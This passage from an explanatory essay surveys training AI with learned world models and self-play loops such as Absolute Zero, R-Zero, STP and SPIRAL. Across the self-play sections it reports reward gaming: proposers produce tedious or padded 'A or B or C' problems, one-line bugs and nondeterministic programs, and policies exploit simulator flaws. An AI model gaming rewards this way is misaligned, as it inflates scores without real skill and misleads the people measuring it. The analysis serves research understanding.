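A little optimism does much more harm in training than in ranking. Suppose a policy really succeeds with probability *p*, and the world model shows every success correctly but also shows a fraction *f* of the failures as successes. The imagined success rate is then

*q* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured something very close to this. It compared the outcomes that world models predicted for 240 robot attempts with those in a conventional simulator, and the baseline models followed the line *q* = 0.919*p* + 0.087. That is almost exactly what the formula gives if *f* is 0.087, or about one failure in 12. With that value, the policy's real success rate determines how many of the imagined successes are false:

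| Real success rate | Imagined success rate | Share of imagined successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |

The model would still rank these three policies correctly, with a perfect correlation, but RL on the weakest one would mostly reinforce failures. A learned simulator is therefore least reliable for tasks the robot can hardly do yet, where practice would be most valuable.

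RL then makes such errors more common, as it does with the flaws of an engineered simulator. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a world model predicting a successful grasp that fails on the real robot. As the policy changes, it also tries movements that are missing from the model's training data, and Jeen warned that a learned simulator can be badly wrong in such cases. A model's good score with existing policies is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate for a policy trained inside it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly argues that a model tuned on familiar policies may incorrectly evaluate a policy that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

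Researchers have several remedies:

- **Train on failures.** Guo and colleagues run the policy on a real robot, record its failures as well as its successes, and retrain the world model on both. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) concentrates on near misses, in which a small error in the robot's movement ruins the attempt.
- **Imagine shorter episodes.** Jiang and colleagues start many imagined attempts just before the critical moment, such as a grasp, so that errors have less time to accumulate.
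- **Update the model.** Once the policy has improved, both WoVR and World-VLA-Loop collect new attempts from it and retrain the world model on them.
- **Discount doubtful episodes.** *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second network to estimate how reliable each imagined attempt is, and gives unreliable ones less weight.
- **Stay close to the data.** Dreamer 4 pays a penalty when its policy departs from the way the recorded players behaved.

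Jiang and colleagues tested their remedies on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each RL method could make 2,500 attempts in LIBERO itself for each group of ten tasks. The world-model methods used those attempts to train their world models, then trained the policy inside those models.

| Training | Average success, all tasks | Success on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
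| Then RL directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Then RL in an earlier world model | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| Then RL in WoVR's world model | 69.5% | 35.8% |

With the same amount of outside experience, practice in the learned model helped far more than ordinary RL, although the earlier model did not help on the longest tasks. However, LIBERO scores are a poor guide to real skill. PolaRiS found that nearly all the policies it tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, while their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

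Results from real robots are therefore more convincing. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1% after RL with feedback from a world model. Guo and colleagues worked on tasks with a lot of contact, such as opening a book and scooping peanuts, and success rose by 39.2 percentage points. Only 11.6 of those points came from imagined attempts, and the other 28 or so came from real practice. The imagined attempts also depended on real practice, because the world model learned its physics partly from the robot's own failures.

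### Simulated websites and users

Language models can act as world models for office work by describing what a website would show after a click. In 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the result of each possible action on a web page before choosing one. Their program, WebDreamer, did better than one that chose without looking ahead, but not as well as one that tried the actions on the test sites and then went back. Predicting an action's result, unlike trying the action on a real site, carries no risk of an accidental purchase.

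DreamGym, which researchers at Meta and several universities presented in November 2025, trains agents in environments that a language model imagines. The model predicts in text how the environment responds and creates new tasks as the agent improves. On a test shop and a text-based household game, agents that practised only in these imagined environments did about as well as agents that practised in the real software. This result is stronger evidence than realistic-looking pages would be, because it measures the skill of a trained policy. But the software was simple, and developers can often train agents on a copy of the real software instead.

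People are harder to simulate. In τ-bench, a 2024 test from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer who asks an assistant to return a purchase or change a flight. The test checks whether the assistant made the correct changes in the database. This measures how well the assistant handles a simulated customer, which indicates how it would handle a real one only if the simulation is good enough.

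Tarek Naous and colleagues at Microsoft found reason to doubt this in 2025. They trained a small language model on real conversations to write as users do, making vague requests and giving details late. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when the new model did. The assistant and the tasks were the same, so the 17-point difference came from GPT-4o being a politer and clearer user. They also found that models trained to be better assistants tend to make worse simulated users.

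### Learning from records

Some of AI's largest advances outside games required no trial-and-error practice. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each word in a text from the words before it, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. Meta pretrained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens this way, without having to label them or simulate a writer.

AlphaFold had far less data, but its data was of very high quality. Each known protein structure paired a sequence of amino acids with a measured shape. AlphaFold also compared related sequences across species, since parts of a protein that touch tend to change together during evolution. Later in training, it learned from its own confident predictions for about 350,000 more sequences. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom,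 compared with almost three ångströms for the next best method.

Simulators of protein folding already existed. In 2011, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a special-purpose supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins as they folded, but this method was far too slow for most proteins. AlphaFold avoided the problem by predicting a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein reaches it. To do this, it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had spent half a century measuring. At a common estimate of around $100,000 each, replacing them would cost about $17 billion.

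Weather forecasting seems to be another case where learning from records worked better than simulation. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of global weather data to predict conditions six hours ahead. It makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, feeding each prediction back in as input, which takes under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures tested.

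But GraphCast is itself a learned simulator, and its training data came partly from a conventional one. Weather stations and satellites don't cover every point in the atmosphere, so meteorologists use a physical simulation to fill the gaps. Models trained on past weather data also work less well for events that the data doesn't contain. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that conventional forecasts still beat GraphCast and similar models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

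In language, protein and weather research, programs could learn from many past cases with known answers. They only had to make predictions, which couldn't change the right answers. But a robot changes its surroundings when it acts. If it nudges a cup, it has to deal with the cup's new position, which may not appear in any recording.

### The robot data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot data in *Science Robotics* in August 2025. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable body of data exists for robots. Goldberg calls this the "100,000-year data gap". The arithmetic holds for 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 13.5 trillion words, which would take 107,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night.

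Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video will close the gap for manipulation soon. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then collecting data while they work. Waymo takes this approach with its cars, as does Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, with its parcel-sorting robots.

The largest robot dataset that a company had described by the end of 2025 was Generalist AI's, which had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of people and robots handling objects. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take almost 1,700 years, although with 100,000 robots working continuously it would take one year.

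The estimate is a comparison with language models and doesn't tell us how much data a robot needs. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels aren't equivalent, and a child handles objects well after a few years. It matters more how quickly robots improve as their data grows. Generalist reported that its models' errors in predicting the next movement followed a power law,

*L*(*D*) = (*D*₀/*D*)ᵃ

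where *D* is the amount of data and *D*₀ and *a* are constants. If *a* were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the error. A network with one billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while networks with seven billion or more kept improving.

Other evidence supports this. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting policies in over 15,000 real trials. Performance in unfamiliar places improved steadily as the data covered more rooms and objects, but adding demonstrations with the same rooms and objects soon stopped helping. Early in 2026, researchers at Nvidia reported that predictions of hand movements improved by a regular amount each time they multiplied their first-person human video by the same factor, up to more than 20,000 hours. Better predictions went along with better performance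 on a real robot hand.

More data therefore seems to bring predictable gains, at least in the ranges tested. But Generalist and Nvidia found this trend in prediction error, and a small fall in that error may or may not make a robot less likely to drop a glass. Generalist's results also come from the company itself. Only Lin and colleagues measured the trend directly in real trials, and only for a few tasks.

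### Practice in the world

Imitation alone rarely makes a robot fast or reliable, so the company Physical Intelligence added RL on real robots. Its model π*0.6, from November 2025, started with pretraining and human demonstrations. Robots then attempted the tasks, and people sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how close each attempt was to success, and the system labelled a movement as good if the prediction improved after it. TD-Gammon's learning method is based on the same idea, which helps identify which of thousands of movements caused a failure. Guo and colleagues point out that the policy then trains on batches of recorded attempts using a form of supervised learning, which suits large networks better than standard RL methods do.

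On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence reported that the robots made espresso for 13 hours in one run and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Each round of practice took hundreds of attempts per task, compared with the thousands of simulated years that OpenAI's robot hand needed for a Rubik's cube. But these are the company's own results, and people still had to supervise and correct the robots. A robot that failed often before would also still be far from reliable with half the failure rate.

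A simulator is therefore not strictly necessary for a robot to learn difficult manipulation. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, used more than 10,000 hours of robot data. If an hour with an operator cost $100, that data would have cost about $1 million, which a large laboratory could already have afforded in 2018. But π0 also started from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web, and nobody had such a model in 2018. Robots had to depend on real experience because there was no good towel simulator, but without that pretraining and a method that could learn from a few hundred attempts, real experience was too slow to be much help.

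## Self-play without an opponent

Language models that learn from checkable answers lack the evenly matched opponent that self-play supplies in Go, so people have had to provide most of the problems they train on. Researchers have tried having one copy of a model generate problems for another copy to solve. Noam Brown objected that the first copy could just generate 30-digit multiplication problems.

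### The proposer and the solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built the best-known loop of this type. One language model acts as both the proposer, which sets problems, and the solver. The problems are about short Python programs:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program, with an input for it.
2. **Check the problem.** A Python interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise it records the output.
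3. **Solve.** The model has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. **Reward.** The interpreter checks the answers. The solver earns a reward for each correct one, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.

If the solver succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposer earns

*r* = 1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

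An impossible problem (*s* = 0) therefore earns nothing, a problem that the solver gets right half the time earns 0.5, and a trivial one (*s* = 1) earns nothing. The formula pays most for rare successes, but a very hard problem usually produces no success at all. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and its true chance of success is *p*. The proposer's average reward is then

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

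This is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about 26%, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right roughly one time in four. That rules out multiplications that the solver has no hope of getting right, but it doesn't rule out tedious ones, because a multiplication with a 26% success rate earns exactly the same reward as an instructive puzzle with that rate.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single program that returns its input. The model had already been pretrained. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop trained it only on programs.

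The paper stresses that this result beat every comparable model trained on human-made problems, the best of which scored 48.6. But that model, trained on 57,000 problems, had started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, not the programming version. Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from the general version, so human-made problems worked better than self-made ones from the same starting point.

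### Letting the model vote on the answers

Absolute Zero needs problems that an interpreter can run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without one. They made two copies of a model and had the first write mathematics questions. The second answered each question ten times, and its most common answer counted as correct. If a share *p* of the answers agreed with the majority, the proposer earned

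*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

less a penalty for repetition. The reward is therefore 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. A question entered the solver's training only if between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

The solver's majority answer can be wrong. If the solver gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. RL then makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The proposer makes this worse by favoring questions that divide the solver, because close votes are the least reliable. VentureBeat reported that the share of majority answers that were correct, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. Huang acknowledged that this was a fundamental problem.

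Test scores followed a similar course. Qwen3-4B, with four billion parameters, rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after 45 training steps, then fell to 46.5 by step 60. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after 15 steps. Neither lost all its gains, but the loop eventually stopped improving scores at every size the researchers tried.

An interpreter in such a loop can both discard faulty problems and mark the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two roles separately with another copy of Qwen3-4B, which predicted the outputs of programs it had written. In some runs, the interpreter's answers set the rewards. In others, the solver received a higher reward when its 16 answers to a question agreed with one another, and the proposer used its own claimed output as the answer key. The study ran both versions with and without a filter that rejected programs that failed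 or gave inconsistent outputs. The model started at about 14% accuracy.

| Source of the rewards | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter's answers | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

At least for this task, discarding bad problems mattered much more than checking answers against the true ones. With the filter, the model learned almost as well from agreement among its own answers as from the true answers. When the filter was removed, training failed even with true answers, because the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on chance or side effects, and the "correct" answer was just whatever one run produced.

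The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Unfiltered training on true answers no longer caused a collapse, but the model hardly improved. Training on agreement still made it worse, and accuracy fell from 53% to as low as 18%. If all 16 answers are the same, each earns the full reward even if it is wrong, so the reward does not push the solver to change. In the Python experiment, using true answers to reward the proposer sped up this collapse, because it encouraged tidy programs for which the solver could easily give the same answer every time.

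A partial filter can also look safer than it is. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the faulty programs, test accuracy barely changed, but the solver's agreement with itself had already diverged well away from correctness during training. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%.

### Does the proposer need to learn?

Zhao's and Huang's groups both left the proposer untrained to test whether it has to improve, as an opponent in Go does. The scores below are averages over programming and mathematics for Absolute Zero, and over mathematics alone for R-Zero. OctoThinker is a family of models based on Meta's Llama.

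| Loop and starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the proposer helped every time, but Absolute Zero achieved four-fifths of its gain without it, and R-Zero achieved between about a quarter and two-thirds. Absolute Zero's test does not fully isolate the effect of training the proposer, because one network does both jobs and training the solver also changes the proposer. Even so, a good part of these gains came from ordinary RL on problems that a pretrained model could already write, and had little to do with the proposer and solver pushing each other to improve.

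Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen mathematics model gained about 21 points on one test from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones. Llama models showed no such effect. RL of almost any kind seems to bring out something that Qwen learned in pretraining, so the Llama results are a fairer guide to how much models learn from these loops. Those gains are real but much smaller than the headline figures. Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from RL on human-made problems, and R-Zero raised the Llama-based OctoThinker models by two to three points.

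### Practising on simple games

*SPIRAL* (2025) keeps the opponent by having a language model play zero-sum games against copies of itself, then tests whether its reasoning has improved in other subjects. One of the games is Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and a single round of betting. The paper reports that playing only this game improved Qwen3-4B by 8% to 9% on both mathematics and general reasoning tests, more than imitating 25,000 games by expert players did.

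Kuhn poker contains no algebra or geometry, so the improvement must come from more general habits. The team pointed to working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. A game also avoids the difficulties of a proposer, because its rules never produce an ambiguous problem and the matches stay even. But Kuhn poker soon stops being useful practice, because its best strategy is simple and a model that has found it has little left to learn from more hands. Since the main result is for a Qwen model, some of the improvement may have little to do with poker.

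### How loops stall when the checker is perfect

Formal proofs give a proposer-solver loop the best possible checker. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a model both to state new theorems and to prove them, because hard existing theorems rarely produce a reward. At one point, the model made 2.5 million attempts at theorems it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of the theorems it had stated itself.

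In Dong and Ma's main experiment, which used Lean, the model wrote 3.6 million theorems and attempted 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of a collection of about 89,000 statements. The previous best was 13.2%, from another group's model that trained repeatedly on its own successful proofs without inventing new theorems. The two models differed in other ways, but Dong and Ma's method also improved faster when they compared the two approaches from the same starting points. The result is better than it looks, because some of the statements can't be proved. Of 20 unproved statements they examined by hand, 13 were unprovable, often because an assumption was missing.

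Dong and Ma expected the proposer to learn shortcuts, so they trained it only on theorems that the prover proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, dropped long-winded statements with short proofs, and gave more weight to topics where many statements remained unproved. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the proposer still tended to concentrate on a few topics, however varied its starting theorems were.

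The same thing happened in software repair. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one copy of a model inserts bugs into real programs, another copy fixes them, and tests check the repairs. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the first copy settled into superficial one-line changes. The researchers got better results with other ways of making bugs, and they turned the second copy's failed repairs into further problems. Starting from a version of Meta's CWM coding model that had not yet undergone RL, they reported gains of 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. A solver trained only on bugs from an earlier run did worse, so a continuing supply of new bugs helped.

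In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a self-play loop for longer to see what would eventually go wrong. They trained a seven-billion-parameter prover on 3,323 Lean problems for 200 rounds. For each problem the prover had not solved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. The reward favoured problems that the prover could solve only occasionally.

After about four million attempted proofs, the proposer began making problems harder by writing statements of the form "A or B or C or D", with more and more alternatives. Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, but the solver first has to find one that is provable, so a statement can be hard without teaching anything useful. Fewer than 10% of the original problems had this form, but more than 80% of the proposer's eventually did, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long.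 Lean checked every proof correctly, but it didn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, which was essentially Brown's worry about multiplications.

As a remedy, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which graded each new problem for simplicity and for relevance to the unsolved one. The Guide kept the problems looking normal but helped the solver surprisingly little. The projected final success rate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the projection could shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data they used. Basing each new problem on an unsolved one made far more difference than the Guide did. When they dropped both, the proposer produced plenty of hard problems, but the loop did no better than ordinary RL.

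They also tried leaving the proposer untrained, which is how AlphaProof generates its practice variants. This worked better than ordinary RL, but the solver soon mastered every problem the proposer could generate. The RL algorithm also mattered. One popular method made the solver so predictable that it solved each problem either every time or never, so the proposer received no reward and stopped learning.

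The full system had a projected success rate about seven points above that of ordinary RL. It also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary RL never solved. This is good evidence that self-made problems can improve a prover more than ordinary RL does, but the system's success rate still levelled off with about a third of the problems unsolved.

Pu and colleagues' loop stalled even with the strict filter. The model learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems qualified for training. Loosening the filter did not help, even when the researchers waited for the model to stabilize before letting through 5% of the faulty programs.

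No theorem rules out these failures. Theoretical work on self-play mostly covers opponents in zero-sum games, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out, while a proposer and a solver are supposed to cooperate. A Go player who makes a pointless move tends to lose the game, but a proposer isn't penalized for setting a pointless problem as long as it has the right success rate.

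### Documents, solvers and judges

One way to keep problems varied is to bring in outside material. In 2025, Bo Liu and colleagues presented SPICE, in which the proposer reads a document and writes a question and answer based on it. The solver must answer without seeing the document. Each document supplies a new subject and some evidence for the answer, so the loop depends less on what the model has already learned. The team reported gains of about 9% in mathematics and 10% in general reasoning. This kind of self-play needs documents written by people, so it is less self-sufficient than AlphaZero's.

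Other groups have looked for more subjects with a reliable checker. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the loop to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest set of delivery routes. The proposer writes a problem and code for it, and conventional optimisation software calculates the best achievable value. The solver receives a reward if it writes a program that reaches the same value. This extends the method beyond proofs and programming puzzles, but only to tasks that somebody can state as equations.

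Open-ended writing has no such software. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to it, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. But a judge derived from the same model may miss the same errors as the solver, and its approval is then worth little more than a majority vote. Even a separate judge can rate work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects.

### How little compute these experiments used

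Generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Bailey and colleagues' run produced just over six billion tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model. Even if the model had trained on all of them, the total would be about four petaflop/s-days, a two-hundredth of what OpenAI Five used in 2019. Dong and Ma's loop ran for fewer rounds but produced 51 billion tokens, so it used at most about 33 petaflop/s-days, a twenty-fifth of OpenAI Five's total.

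These experiments therefore can't show that proposer-solver loops would fail with a great deal of compute. Some results suggest that scale helps. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a programming model with three billion parameters, 10.2 to one with seven billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. But the models were small and the runs were short. AI companies could afford runs hundreds of times larger, and they publish little about whether they train their best models this way.

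The stalls in theorem proving seem to have come from the method. The proof checker was perfect, and researchers got past some of the stalls without a larger computer by changing the RL algorithm or by tying new problems to unsolved ones.

Pu and colleagues' results support the simulation explanation, if the check on whether a problem makes sense counts as part of the simulator. Their filter made the difference between 71% and 0.2% with the same model and RL algorithm. R-Zero is a partial exception. It had no outside checker, yet in Huang and colleagues' own comparison it beat Absolute Zero at mathematics with all four starting models. However, R-Zero had the advantage of practising on mathematics rather than programs, and the comparison ended after 45 steps, before the 4B model's scores began to fall. A pretrained model's own judgement can evidently be good enough over a short run.

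A robot would need much more than a way to check answers. For physical tasks, Bailey and colleagues suggest that a language model could choose the goal, a world model such as Genie could generate the surroundings, and a vision-language model could judge whether the robot succeeded. But the proposer would be rewarded for any task with the right success rate. If a task with a mug worked one time in four because the simulated gripper sometimes passed through the handle, the proposer would still be rewarded and would then set more tasks with mugs.
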